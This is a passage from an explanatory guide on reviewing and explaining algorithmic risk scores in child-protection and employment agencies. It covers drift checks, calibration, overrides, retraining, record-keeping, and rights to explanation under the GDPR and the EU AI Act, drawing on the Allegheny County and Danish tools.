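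An agency can test whether the list of main indicators helps caseworkers find mistakes by giving them closed cases from several years ago, with some of the scores or records altered, and comparing staff who have the list with staff who don't. Errors in scores are too rare and too dangerous to wait for, and no agency should plant them in live cases. However, people may be more alert in an exercise than at the end of a busy day.

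#### What counts as success

Surveys of trust and counts of how often staff follow the tool can lead to the wrong conclusion. In this invented example, each group makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the model is right in 700 of them.

| | Score alone | Score plus list |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, caseworker follows it | 630 | 665 |
| Model wrong, caseworker overrules it | 90 | 45 |
| **Correct decisions** | **720** | **710** |
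| Decisions that follow the model | 840 | 920 |

With the list, caseworkers follow the model in 92% of cases instead of 84%, and would probably say they trust it more. But they catch only half as many of its mistakes, so they make 10 fewer correct decisions. The agency therefore needs to report caseworkers' decisions separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

Accuracy is hard to measure when the decision changes the outcome. If a high rating leads to intensive support, and the person finds work because of that support, a correct rating will count as a mistake. The agency should therefore also compare outcomes for everyone in the two groups, such as the share still out of work after a year. This comparison is fair because the groups are randomised, and nobody has to judge whether each rating was correct. Outcomes recorded by another organisation, like the hospital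 visits in Colorado, are especially useful because they do not depend on whom the agency chose to watch.

The agency should break down the results by the groups that matter most, for example by nationality, sex, age and disability, and show both missed cases and needless interventions for each. It has to choose these groups in advance, because comparing dozens of groups will turn up some differences by chance. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, the study would need about 20 times as many cases in total to give an estimate as precise as the one for everybody. If the agency cannot collect that many, it should report the result as uncertain, because failing to find a difference does not show that the groups fared equally.

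Before the test, the agency should write down what it will do for each possible result. If the list clearly improves decisions and no group appears to be worse off, the agency can extend it to other offices. If accuracy does not change, the list may still be worth keeping because it helps staff correct records or explain a decision to the person it affects, but the agency should not claim that it improves decisions. If the harm comes mainly from one entry, as with college education, the agency can add a sentence explaining that entry and test the new version against the old one.

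## Reviewing the indicators and the model at set intervals

A model that worked at launch can become inaccurate even if nobody changes it. Agencies redesign their forms, clinics adopt new diagnostic codes, and a recession puts different people out of work. Analysts call such changes drift. To catch drift, an agency needs scheduled reviews of the indicators, the model's errors and how staff use the tool.

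The first version of Allegheny County's screening tool was affected by drift. The county's Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the definitions and categories of behavioural health diagnoses changed after the period covered by the training data, so some indicators became much more or much less common than they had been in that data. The tool had no automatic check for this, so analysts had to find the changes by hand. The county later wrote that automatic detection should have been part of the original design, and began building an alert system.

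### The order and timing of a review

The order of the checks matters because an early finding can explain a strange result later. If a clinic has changed its codes, an analyst who checks the model's accuracy first might retrain the model when only a data field needed correcting.

1. Confirm that staff and software still record each indicator in the same way.
2. Compare the people scored now with those in the training data.
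3. Check calibration, overall and by group.
4. Compare the indicators' contributions with those from earlier reviews.
5. Read a sample of overrides.
6. Decide whether to keep, repair or withdraw the model.
7. Record the results, the decision and the reasons for it.

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every month | Missing values and zeros, how common each indicator and score is, average contributions, overrides, delays between a report and its score |
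| Once outcomes are known | Calibration overall and by group, how well the model ranks people, missed cases |
| Right after a major event | Everything in the monthly check, plus the effect of the event itself |

Events that call for an early review include a new records system, a change in the law or in eligibility rules, a sudden rise in unemployment, a new threshold, and several complaints about the same indicator.

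The outcome label determines how long the agency must wait before it can compare scores with outcomes. Allegheny's label covers two years. An employment service that predicts a year out of work and launches its model in January 2027 can't check January's scores until early 2028. Analysts can get an earlier warning by tracking outcomes over a shorter period. If 85% of people in the training data who scored about 70 were still out of work after three months, and the figure is now 95%, the agency should investigate before the year is up.

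Monthly checks can also produce too many warnings. The second version of Allegheny's tool gives weight to 126 indicators. If analysts tested each one every month at the usual 5% level, chance alone would set off about six alerts each time. So an alert should also require a change large enough to affect people's scores.

The county's leaders have reviewed monthly quality reports since the launch. When asked whether it would improve the tool over time, the county described a rebuild in 2018 but gave no date for another. An agency can reasonably rebuild its model at irregular intervals, as long as it decides in advance which findings will trigger a rebuild.

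### Checking how the indicators are recorded

For each indicator, the analyst needs to know which field it comes from, who fills it in, what counts as a "yes" and when any of these last changed. A field's meaning can change even if its name stays the same. In Pennsylvania, for example, the law limits how long the case system keeps earlier reports about a family. The shortest limit, for unfounded reports, is one year and 120 days. If lawmakers extended it, the system would show more earlier reports for many families whose circumstances had not changed.

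The analyst can also recalculate a sample of last month's indicators and compare them with the values the tool used. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* made this comparison to study the software fault that turned real counts into zeros. Some differences had a harmless cause; for instance, staff may name a different person as the alleged perpetrator as they learn more about a case. Indicators that differ unusually often, or always in the same direction, are warning signs.

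This comparison can reveal problems that tests on historical records miss. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some of the tool's queries searched the tables of finished records, although the data were still in temporary tables during a call. A test on completed cases would not reveal this error, because by then the data have reached the tables being searched.

A review takes more work when there are more indicators. The county's developers first built about 1,000, many nearly identical, each with its own script. When analysts found an error, they had to correct every affected script separately. Compiling about six years of past referrals took almost two weeks of computer time. For the birth records added in the second version, the developers built only indicators they expected to matter and wrote rules to detect invalid and extreme values.

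### Comparing today's cases with the training data

The population stability index measures how much the mix of cases has changed since training:

PSI = Σ (now − then) × ln(now / then)

Here "then" is a category's share of the training cases, "now" is its share of current cases, and ln is the natural logarithm. The analyst does this calculation for each category and adds up the results. If the shares have not changed, the index is 0. Suppose 20% of jobseekers in the training data had no qualification, and 30% have none now:

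| Category | Then | Now | (now − then) × ln(now / then) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No qualification | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × 0.405 = 0.041 |
| Has a qualification | 80% | 70% | −0.10 × −0.134 = 0.013 |
| **Index** | | | **0.054** |

If the share had risen to 50%, the index would be 0.30 × 0.916 + (−0.30) × (−0.470), or about 0.42.

Analysts usually treat an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a large one. These cut-offs are rules of thumb from credit scoring, and they don't depend on how many cases the agency has. With ten age bands and only 100 new cases, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. With 10,000 new cases, even an index of 0.01 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

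The cut-offs also don't depend on how many points an indicator is worth. In an earlier example, a serious health limitation added 40 points to the scores of the 2% of jobseekers who had one. Suppose a fault erases almost all of these entries and the recorded share falls to 0.1%. The index is only about 0.06, which counts as stable, yet nearly everyone with a serious health limitation has lost 40 points. For rare indicators, analysts should look at the number of cases as well as the index.

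The overlap between indicators can also change. If 30% of jobseekers have been out of work for over a year and 20% are over 55, the share with both could rise from 6% to 15% while both totals stay the same. The index for each indicator would stay at 0, even though the invented employment model adds 20 extra points for having both. An index for the scores themselves may detect the change.

The analyst has to use the same unit in both periods for that comparison. Allegheny's developers set the 20 score levels so that each covered 5% of the children in their data, so scores of 18 to 20 covered 15%. But screeners see the highest score of any child on a referral, and when the second version launched, 24% of referrals fell under the high-risk protocol. An analyst who compared 24% of referrals with 15% of children could mistake the effect of using the highest score for drift.

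### Checking calibration

The stability index can't detect a change in the link between indicators and outcomes. If employers stop hiring, the same kinds of people may register as before but take much longer to find work. To detect this, analysts need to compare predicted and observed outcomes.

Suppose 500 people had an average score of 30%, so the model predicted 150 outcomes, but 210 occurred. If the model were right, the typical chance variation would be about 10 outcomes (√(500 × 0.3 × 0.7)), and the total would fall between 130 and 170 about 19 times in 20. The actual total was 60 above the prediction, almost six times the typical variation. If the model were right, the probability of a total that high would be less than one in ten million.

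This calculation assumes that the 500 outcomes are independent. But siblings often enter care together, and one factory closure can put hundreds of people out of work, so the real variation may be larger. An analyst can allow for this by counting each family once or by comparing results between areas.

A model can be right overall and wrong for every group. In this invented example, both groups have an average score of 30%:

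| Group | People | Predicted outcomes | Observed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | 200 | 60 | 84 |
| 55 or under | 800 | 240 | 216 |
| **Everyone** | **1,000** | **300** | **300** |

The agency would underestimate the risk for older jobseekers by 12 percentage points, even though the total is exactly right. The analyst should run the same check for low, middle and high scores, since errors at the two ends can also cancel out.

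#### Outcomes known only for investigated cases

The excess of 60 outcomes is too large to be due to chance, but the model may still be right. Suppose a child-protection agency receives 1,000 reports with an average score of 30%, and screeners investigate the half in which the caller's account sounds most worrying.

| Reports | Number | Predicted cases of harm | Actual cases of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
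| Investigated | 500 | 150 | 210 |
| Not investigated | 500 | 150 | 90, unknown to the agency |
| **All** | **1,000** | **300** | **300** |

The scores are right on average, but the agency sees only the first row and concludes that they are too low. That row differs from the rest because the screeners used information the model doesn't have. If analysts raised every score to match the first row, the model would greatly overestimate the risk for everyone else.

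Training data can have the same gap. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had 82,211 records for the second version of its tool, one for each child on each referral, but trained and tested the model only on the 45,801 that had led to an investigation. The tool then scored all new referrals, including the kinds that screeners had usually dismissed.

A random sample avoids this problem. DWP's control cases and the Dutch student-finance samples, described earlier, show what happens among people the model would not have picked. But child-protection agencies can't leave dangerous cases alone to create a sample, and investigating randomly chosen low-risk families would be intrusive.

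Another option is to check the scores against an outcome that someone outside the agency records for all children. Allegheny's developers used visits to the local children's hospital. The odds of an injury visit (the chance of a visit divided by the chance of none) were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. The ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children, so the scores were a weaker guide to injuries among Black children.

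The developers also checked whether the score predicted cancer, which a maltreatment score should not do. They found no strong link overall and concluded that the tool was identifying only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. But among non-Black children the ratio for cancer was 1.68, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the link with injuries may therefore reflect something other than maltreatment, such as how often families use the hospital.

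#### Decisions that change the data

Effective support can make an accurate risk score look too high. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers each have a 70% risk of staying out of work, and the agency gives them all intensive support because they score above a threshold of 60. A year later only 500 are still out of work, so the scores look 20 points too high. If analysts retrain the model on these outcomes, it will give similar people a score of 50, so they will no longer qualify for the support and 700 of the next 1,000 will stay out of work.

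To avoid this, the agency has to record who received help and estimate what would have happened without it, as the Swedish employment service has tried to do since 2023. Comparing people just above and just below the threshold can help, because their scores are similar but the agency offered support to only one group.

In child protection, a high score that is wrong can look right if it leads staff to intervene and that intervention is the outcome the model predicts. The ACLU raises this concern about Allegheny County, where the tool influences which families the agency investigates. The county replies that a judge decides on removals and that lawyers represent parents, children and the county. The investigators also don't see the score. These safeguards limit this effect but can't eliminate it, because an investigation makes a removal more likely.

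### The Danish child-protection tool

The risk of feedback was greater in the Danish tool Decision Support. Researchers tested it on 208 cases in two municipalities between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) obtained its formula through a freedom of information request and audited it in *Failing Our Youngest*. The tool was a linear model with nine indicators that scored each child from 1 to 10.

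The developers trained the model on about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days of a report, the authorities placed the child outside the home, received a severe report such as one of physical abuse, or started a preventive measure. Preventive measures can include practical help for the family, which is weak evidence of maltreatment. Social workers can also start these measures after seeing the score.

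The pilot suggests that scores influenced staff. Social workers changed their own risk rating in 21% of cases after seeing the tool's score. One raised a 16-year-old's rating from 4 to 8 after the tool gave a 10. If that higher rating had led to an intervention, the tool would have appeared right.

#### Testing the formula with invented children

Hansen and colleagues did not have the training data, so they entered invented children into the formula and changed one detail at a time.

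| Invented child | Score |
|---|---|
| Aged 17, no reports | 8 |
| Aged 12, one report that is not classed as severe | 7 |
| Newborn, one report of substance abuse by a parent | 6 |

This order follows from the model's weights. Each year of age adds about 1.1 percentage points to the model's estimate before the tool converts it to the 10-point scale. A report of parental substance abuse adds about 10.2 percentage points for the type of report, roughly as much as nine years of age. The newborn's estimate starts so much lower than the teenager's that these points, plus those for having any report at all, do not close the gap.

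Hansen and colleagues think the model gave age so much weight because the authorities receive more reports about older children and place more of them outside the home. Young children may be unable to describe abuse, so a lack of reports doesn't mean they are safe. The training data also left out children whom nobody had reported, including the many teenagers who were doing well.

The auditors could not check calibration by age. The model might have passed such a check, because teenagers may really have had more placements and preventive measures, but it would still have been a poor guide to danger. A calibration check compares the model's predictions with its label, so reviewers also need to check whether the label still represents what the agency cares about.

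One of the audit's criticisms is probably less serious. The developers rescaled the indicators using all the data before setting some aside for testing, so information from the test cases leaked into training. With 120,000 records, the averages would have been nearly the same without the test cases. But the developers declined to share their evaluation, so the auditors could not find out how well the tool performed.

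### Comparing contributions over time

A reviewer who looked only at the list of main indicators could miss a serious problem or see one that does not exist. The table uses the invented employment model, with the average over all jobseekers as the reference and the score read as a percentage risk. The jobseeker in the example has been out of work for over a year, is over 55 and has no qualification.

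| Situation | Over a year out of work | Over 55 | No qualification | Score | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 22.4 | 18.4 | 6 | 70 | 70% |
| Finding work becomes harder for everyone | 22.4 | 18.4 | 6 | 70 | 82% |
| More jobseekers have been out of work for over a year | 16 | 20 | 6 | 70 | 70% |

In the second row, every score is 12 points too low, but the list of main indicators is the same as at launch. The model doesn't account for the change in the job market, so no explanation of the model can reveal it.

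In the third row, the share of jobseekers out of work for over a year has risen from 30% to 50%, and the analyst has updated the reference group. This jobseeker's time out of work is now closer to the average, so age moves to the top of the list, even though the jobseeker's record, the model and the score have not changed.

Analysts can separate these effects by calculating contributions twice, once with the original reference group and once with a current one. If only the second set has changed, the reference group has changed. If the first set has changed for people with identical records, someone has altered the model or the explanation software. Average contributions across all cases can also change because more people have an indicator, so analysts should compare these averages with the stability index.

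### Reading overrides

Overrides can reveal faults long before the outcomes are known. In the Danish pilot, the tool gave a score of 1 to a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect. The social worker had rated the case 9 and kept that rating after seeing the score. Hansen and colleagues worked out that only the child's age could have produced such a low score. A reviewer who read that case could have found the problem with age during the pilot.

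For each override, the reviewer notes what the caseworker knew that was not in the model's data, whether a record was wrong, and whether the same reason has come up before. Once outcomes are known, the agency can check which kinds of override were justified. Reviewers should also read a sample of cases in which staff followed the tool, since staff may have accepted its mistakes.

A high override rate doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Under the first version of Allegheny's tool, staff investigated only about 61% of the referrals it marked for mandatory investigation. The county found that many of these referrals were about older children, and that the allegations did not seem to screeners like abuse or neglect. The children scored high because of their long history with services. Hospital data confirmed that they had a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. The county concluded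 that it should look for ways to support them outside the child-protection system, which retraining the model would not have achieved.

Other overrides did point to a fault in the design. The part of the tool that predicted further reports gave high scores to families in custody disputes, where people call repeatedly about the same issue. Screeners considered many of these cases unsuitable for investigation. This was one reason the county stopped predicting further reports in 2018.

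The review should also check whether staff use the tool as intended. In late 2017, when Allegheny's hotline was short of staff and calls had increased, screeners began sorting referrals by apparent seriousness into three piles before running the tool. Some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile received high scores when staff ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. Front-line managers had not reported the problem, and the county admitted it was lucky to have noticed. The county now tracks the time between each referral, its score and the decision.

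### Choosing a response

| Finding | Response to consider first |
|---|---|
| Staff or software record an indicator differently | Correct the field, or remove it and retrain |
| All scores are too low or too high by a similar amount | Recalibrate |
| Scores are wrong for one group, or the model ranks people worse than before | Retrain |
| The scores are right, but the agency has more or fewer places | Move the threshold |
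| The label does not represent what the agency cares about | Suspend the tool until there is a better label |

#### Recalibrating

Recalibration corrects the level of the scores without changing how each indicator contributes to them. In a logistic regression or an explainable boosting machine, the analyst can add a constant to everyone's total before the model converts it to a probability. Suppose people with a score of 30% actually have the outcome 42% of the time. Adding about 0.52 to everyone's total raises their score to 42%. The same change raises a score of 10% to 16% and one of 60% to 72%.

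Recalibration keeps people in the same order, so it makes no difference to an agency that takes the 500 highest scores. It matters if staff see the probability or the agency uses a fixed threshold. With a fixed threshold, more people will cross it after recalibration, and the agency needs places for them.

#### Retraining, and what happened in Allegheny

Retraining fits new weights and may also bring in new indicators or a new label. Allegheny has done this several times.

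| Version | In use | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 to November 2018 | Predicted removals and further reports |
| 2 | From late 2018 | Predicted removals only; added birth records and the current allegations; removed benefit records and most behavioural health indicators |
| "2.1" (the ACLU's name) | In 2021 | Slightly different weights |
| 3 | By early 2023 | Again included diagnoses of behavioural and mental health disorders |

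The county removed the benefit and behavioural health data from version 2 because the old and new records no longer matched. It added the allegations because screeners asked for them and had more confidence in a score that included them. The developers had left the allegations out because screeners could assess them themselves. A model that includes the allegations may predict better, but it also counts information that screeners already weigh.

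The county's accuracy figures are only weak evidence that review improved the tool. The county first reported that version 1 ranked pairs of children correctly about 77% to 78% of the time. It later lowered this to 70% because siblings were in both the training data and the test data. Version 2 reached 76%, but the developers had changed both the indicators and the statistical method, so the gain can't be credited to any one change. They also tested version 2 on referrals from 2010 to 2014, so the figure doesn't show how well it worked on cases after its launch.

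To learn whether retraining helps, an agency should keep the old version of the model running alongside the new one. Both can score the same new cases, with staff seeing only one version's scores. Once the outcomes are known, analysts can compare the two versions, allowing for the influence of the scores that staff saw.

#### Dropping an indicator

An agency may want to remove an indicator because it is unreliable, unfair or impossible for the person to change. But when the model is retrained without it, correlated indicators can replace its effect on the score, much as duplicated indicators share points.

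Suppose a simple model gives people over 55 a score of 40 and everyone else 20, and both scores are correct. Of 1,000 jobseekers, 200 are over 55. The agency removes age, but the retrained model can use "over 30 years of work history", which applies to 160 of the older people and 40 of the others.

| Group | Score with age | Average score without age |
|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | 40 | 33 |
| 55 or under | 20 | 21.75 |

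More than half of the gap between the groups remains, although age no longer appears on any list. The new model is also less accurate for the 40 older jobseekers with a shorter work history, who now score 21 instead of 40 and so may miss out on help.

The ACLU's audit tested such removals on Allegheny's data. The researchers retrained the model in use in 2021 without any indicators from juvenile probation records. Its accuracy in ranking pairs fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. It fell by the same amount when they removed the "ever in" indicators, which record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, or has ever been eligible for certain benefits.

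These indicators affect some groups much more than others. A household member had a juvenile probation record in 27% of referrals involving Black households and 9% of other referrals. The model could also raise a child's score by up to three points out of 20 if the alleged perpetrator had used behavioural health services. Because removing such indicators reduces accuracy so little, the ACLU argues that keeping them is a policy choice.

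Removing the "ever in" indicators does not eliminate unequal treatment, however. Among referrals with five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of those involving Black households and 30% of the others. Without these indicators, the gap shrank from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6, so most of it came from elsewhere in the tool.

One likely source of the racial disparity, which a review of the indicators alone would miss, is the rule that gives a household the highest score of any child in it. The ACLU found that Black and non-Black children received most individual scores at similar rates. After the scores were combined for each household, 33% of Black households counted as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households.

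#### The county's replies

The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none by the time it published. Ho and Burke (2023), in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination*, report that the county defended disability-related data as "predictive of the outcomes" and said that parents with disabilities may need additional support. The county also said it had updated the tool several times, sometimes removing such data. According to Youth Today's *Here’s how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, the county did not answer detailed questions about criticisms of the data, including the ACLU's.

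An indicator can predict the label without predicting harm. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability, told the Associated Press that people with disabilities are overrepresented in the child-welfare system, but that there is no evidence they harm their children at higher rates.

The county has a stronger argument about race. In its 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a study of the highest-risk referrals, in which the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool's launch. This is compatible with the ACLU's results, because the study compares decisions made with and without the tool, while the ACLU compares the tool with other possible versions. The tool could have reduced the gap, and a version without the disputed indicators might reduce it further.

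#### Moving the threshold or withdrawing the tool

Moving the threshold changes who receives a recommendation but doesn't change the scores. If all scores are 12 points too low, lowering the threshold from 50 to 38 would restore the original recommendations. Caseworkers would still see the wrong risk for each person, so recalibration is the better fix. A new threshold makes sense when the agency's capacity or priorities have changed.

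Allegheny has widened its rule for recommending dismissal. In 2019 the rule applied to scores below 11 when every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024 it covered scores up to 12 and children aged seven or older. A change like this needs its own check of the children the agency decided not to investigate, because any mistakes will mostly occur among them.

An agency should withdraw a tool if it can't correct a serious error or if the tool's label is no longer defensible. Oregon dropped its child-protection tool in June 2022 because of concerns about fairness. The Danish team developed a new version of Decision Support, but legal experts questioned whether testing it on real cases was lawful. Further trials were on hold when Hansen and colleagues published their audit. They recommend an independent audit before any new trial and continual monitoring of any tool in use.

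The agency also needs a procedure for working without the tool and should practise it before an emergency. Otherwise managers may keep a faulty model running because staff have no other way to get through their cases.

### Recording the review

After each review, the agency should keep a dated record of the data, the checks, the results, the decision, who made it and why, even if it decides to change nothing. The software should store the model version, threshold and reference group with every score, so that analysts can later reproduce the score and its list of main indicators.

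Published results can be hard to interpret without version numbers and dates. Allegheny County's 2024 summary labels scores from July 2019 to December 2020 as version 3, although the ACLU found that a form of version 2 was in use in 2021. Analysts may have recalculated the older scores with the newer model, but the label doesn't indicate whether they did. The methodology report mentioned on the county Department of Human Services' public page dates from May 2019, before version 3.

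A new version of the model can also hide a person's progress. Singh and Castillo warn that if a prison changes its model between two assessments, a prisoner's rehabilitation may not lower the score, because the new model may give less weight to whatever has improved. Similarly, in the invented employment model, gaining a qualification would lower a jobseeker's score from 70 to 60, but a new version that ignored qualifications might still give 70. When the agency adopts a new version, it can score each current case with both versions and tell the caseworker how much of any change comes from the person's record and how much from the model.

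## Giving reasons and answering for decisions to people outside the agency

A person who challenges a decision may ask several questions, and the caseworker who signed the decision letter can usually answer only one or two. Courts, regulators, journalists and members of parliament ask other questions. The agency therefore has to decide in advance who will answer each question, and keep the records those people will need.

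### Who can answer which question

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you make this decision about me? | The caseworker | Notes of the case and of the caseworker's own reason |
| Why did the model give me this score? | An analyst | The stored inputs and the version of the model that computed the score |
| How often is the model wrong about people like me? | An analyst | Calibration and error rates by group |
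| Why does a score of 50 lead to this recommendation? | The managers who set the threshold | Their written reasons, including the number of places |
| Why do you predict removals from home, and not harm? | The head of the agency | The reasons for choosing the outcome label |
| Why do you use a tool at all? | The head of the agency | Evidence that it improves on the alternatives |

A list of main indicators helps to explain only how a person got their score. If a jobseeker with 49 points asks why the service refused support, a caseworker can use the list to explain the 49, but only the managers can explain why the limit is 50.

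Officials at DWP, the British benefits department, can explain why they refused an advance. But they don't know whether a model referred the request for checking, so DWP needs someone else to tell the claimant why the department checked it.

### When caseworkers must follow the score

Berman and colleagues argue that caseworkers who are formally responsible for a decision must be able to oversee the tool and weigh other relevant considerations in making the final decision. The Swedish employment service did not meet this condition in 2020, when caseworkers signed letters they could not edit and could rarely overturn a refusal. Such a caseworker can only refer a complaint to the analysts. The analysts can reply that the model only recommends, and the managers can reply that a caseworker made the decision. Berman and colleagues also found that the service's managers lacked a thorough technical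 understanding of the neural network, so they could not have told a jobseeker much more.

An agency can use its own figures to check whether caseworkers have any real control. Suppose caseworkers changed 2 of 5,000 recommendations last year, and analysts later find that the model was wrong in 1,000 of those cases. The agency can't credibly describe the caseworkers' approval as a safeguard, even if their job description calls it one.

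An appeal has a similar weakness if the people who hear it can't change the tool. DWP says claimants can appeal against a decision on an advance in the standard way, with no separate process for the model. A successful appeal corrects only one payment. Suppose a faulty data field has raised 400 people's scores, and 20 of them appeal and win. The other 380 still have the wrong score, and the same fault will affect next month's claimants. To prevent this, the people who hear appeals need the authority to have the field corrected and everyone affected rescored.

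Advisory boards often lack such authority. Amsterdam tested its welfare model on live applications even though its council of benefit recipients opposed the project. An agency can still learn a lot from an advisory board, but it should make clear that the board only advises, and the agency should publish its reasons whenever it rejects the board's advice.

### What to keep for each case

To reconstruct a decision after the model has changed, the agency needs a record from when the decision was made. The example uses the invented jobseeker with a score of 70.

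| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as they stood when the software computed the score | Out of work for 14 months, aged 58, no qualification |
| Score and time | 70, on 8 March 2027 at 10:42 |
| Model version | 2.3 |
| Threshold and any other rules | 50, no age rule |
| List shown, with its reference group and exact wording | Over a year out of work +30, over 55 +20, no qualification +10, compared with a person who has none of the three |
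| Decision, and who made it | Intensive support, caseworker 114 |
| The caseworker's reason | "About 40 applications and no interviews. Wants help with applications." |

Suppose this jobseeker objects a year later to the compulsory meetings that come with intensive support. By then they have gained a qualification, and the service has a new model: 10 + 15L + 10A + 10LA, where L again stands for over a year out of work and A for being over 55. An official could compute four scores:

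| | Record at the time | Record today |
|---|---|---|
| **Model at the time** | 70 | 60 |
| **Model today** | 45 | 45 |

Only the original score of 70 explains the decision. An official who ran today's model would get 45, which is below the threshold, and might tell the jobseeker that the service had made a mistake.

The agency can store a version number with each case instead of a copy of the model, as long as it keeps every version of the model and the explanation software in working order. It should also store the list of main indicators, because explanation methods that rely on random samples may produce a different list when run again.

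Caseworkers have to give their reasons in their own words. If the software fills in the top indicators by default, the agency won't be able to tell later whether the caseworker considered anything else.

Disputes can outlast a short storage period. In the Austrian case described below, a court ruled in October 2019 that a company had given a customer too little information, and the parties were still arguing in February 2025 about what it had to tell her. But data-protection law doesn't allow agencies to keep personal data for longer than they need it. A sensible period lasts until the time limit for appeals has passed and the outcome is known, with an extension for any case in dispute.

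### The GDPR and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. When a company or agency makes such a decision about someone, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

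The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal.

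An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that a woman scored by a company should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted her to see scores that the company had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The CJEU added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. The CJEU also required the company to explain any difference between the score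 it had sent her and the assessment behind the refusal.

#### Would a list of main indicators be enough?

The CJEU did not consider lists of main indicators, so they have to be judged by its general standard. A list that only names the indicators, like the one in the Swedish employment letters, would probably fail, because the reader can't tell how the data led to the result. A list that also gives each indicator's recorded value and contribution is better, but it still leaves out the threshold and any other personal data the model used.

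A counterfactual explanation is closer to what the court suggested. The employment service could tell the jobseeker that it would not have recommended intensive support if they had been out of work for a year or less. Analysts can check this by rerunning the model itself. This is safer than relying on LIME's approximation of the model, which may not reflect the principles "actually applied".

#### Secrets and other people's data

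Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further information. The CJEU held that a company can't decide this for itself and must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An agency that buys a commercial model should therefore make sure its contract lets it hand over such information.

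The same procedure applies to other people's data. A child-protection score may depend on the records of a former partner or a grandparent, and a parent who asks for an explanation has no automatic right to read them. A judge can examine those records and decide how much the parent may see.

#### When a caseworker makes the decision

Most agencies that use risk scores say that a member of staff makes the decision, but this may not be enough to put their decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that computing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an agency whose caseworkers almost always follow the score might owe people an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The court did not say how often decisions must follow the score for this to apply.

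Even where that provision doesn't apply, Article 15 gives people access to the personal data an agency holds about them. The CJEU indicated that this includes a profile the company itself generated, so a jobseeker could normally ask for the recorded entries and the score. National law can restrict this right, for example to protect the rights of others.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which covers decisions made by people. Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements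 of the decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services.

A list of main indicators would provide only part of the explanation. To explain the system's role, the employment service would have to say that a score of 50 or more produces a recommendation and that the caseworker can reject it. The main elements of the decision would include the caseworker's own reason, such as the 40 applications without an interview.

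Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the Act's right to an explanation doesn't apply where EU or national law restricts it, or where EU law already provides for it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before the Act was adopted points out that this right adds little if the GDPR already contains one, but argues that it can still be useful. The CJEU has since confirmed the GDPR right, so the AI Act's right matters most where a caseworker actually makes the decision and the GDPR right may not apply.

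#### Oversight and monitoring

Other articles concern the agency's control over the tool. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard the output or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A list of main indicators may help these people interpret a score, but it does not give them the authority to reject it.

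Article 26 also requires organisations to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for the case record described above. If a child-protection agency predicts removals within two years but keeps its logs for only six months, it will delete them before it can check the predictions against two years of outcomes. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, and Article 72 requires developers to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. An agency that builds its own model has the duties of both developer and user.

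#### The new dates

The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers systems for access to essential services. Public authorities may have longer to adapt systems already in use, because the Act as adopted gave them until August 2030.

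The starting date for the right to an explanation is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, and the right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. People may have had the right since then, or it may have no effect until December 2027, when the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply. An agency that already gives proper reasons under the GDPR and its national law has little to lose by assuming the earlier date.

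### American rules on reasons

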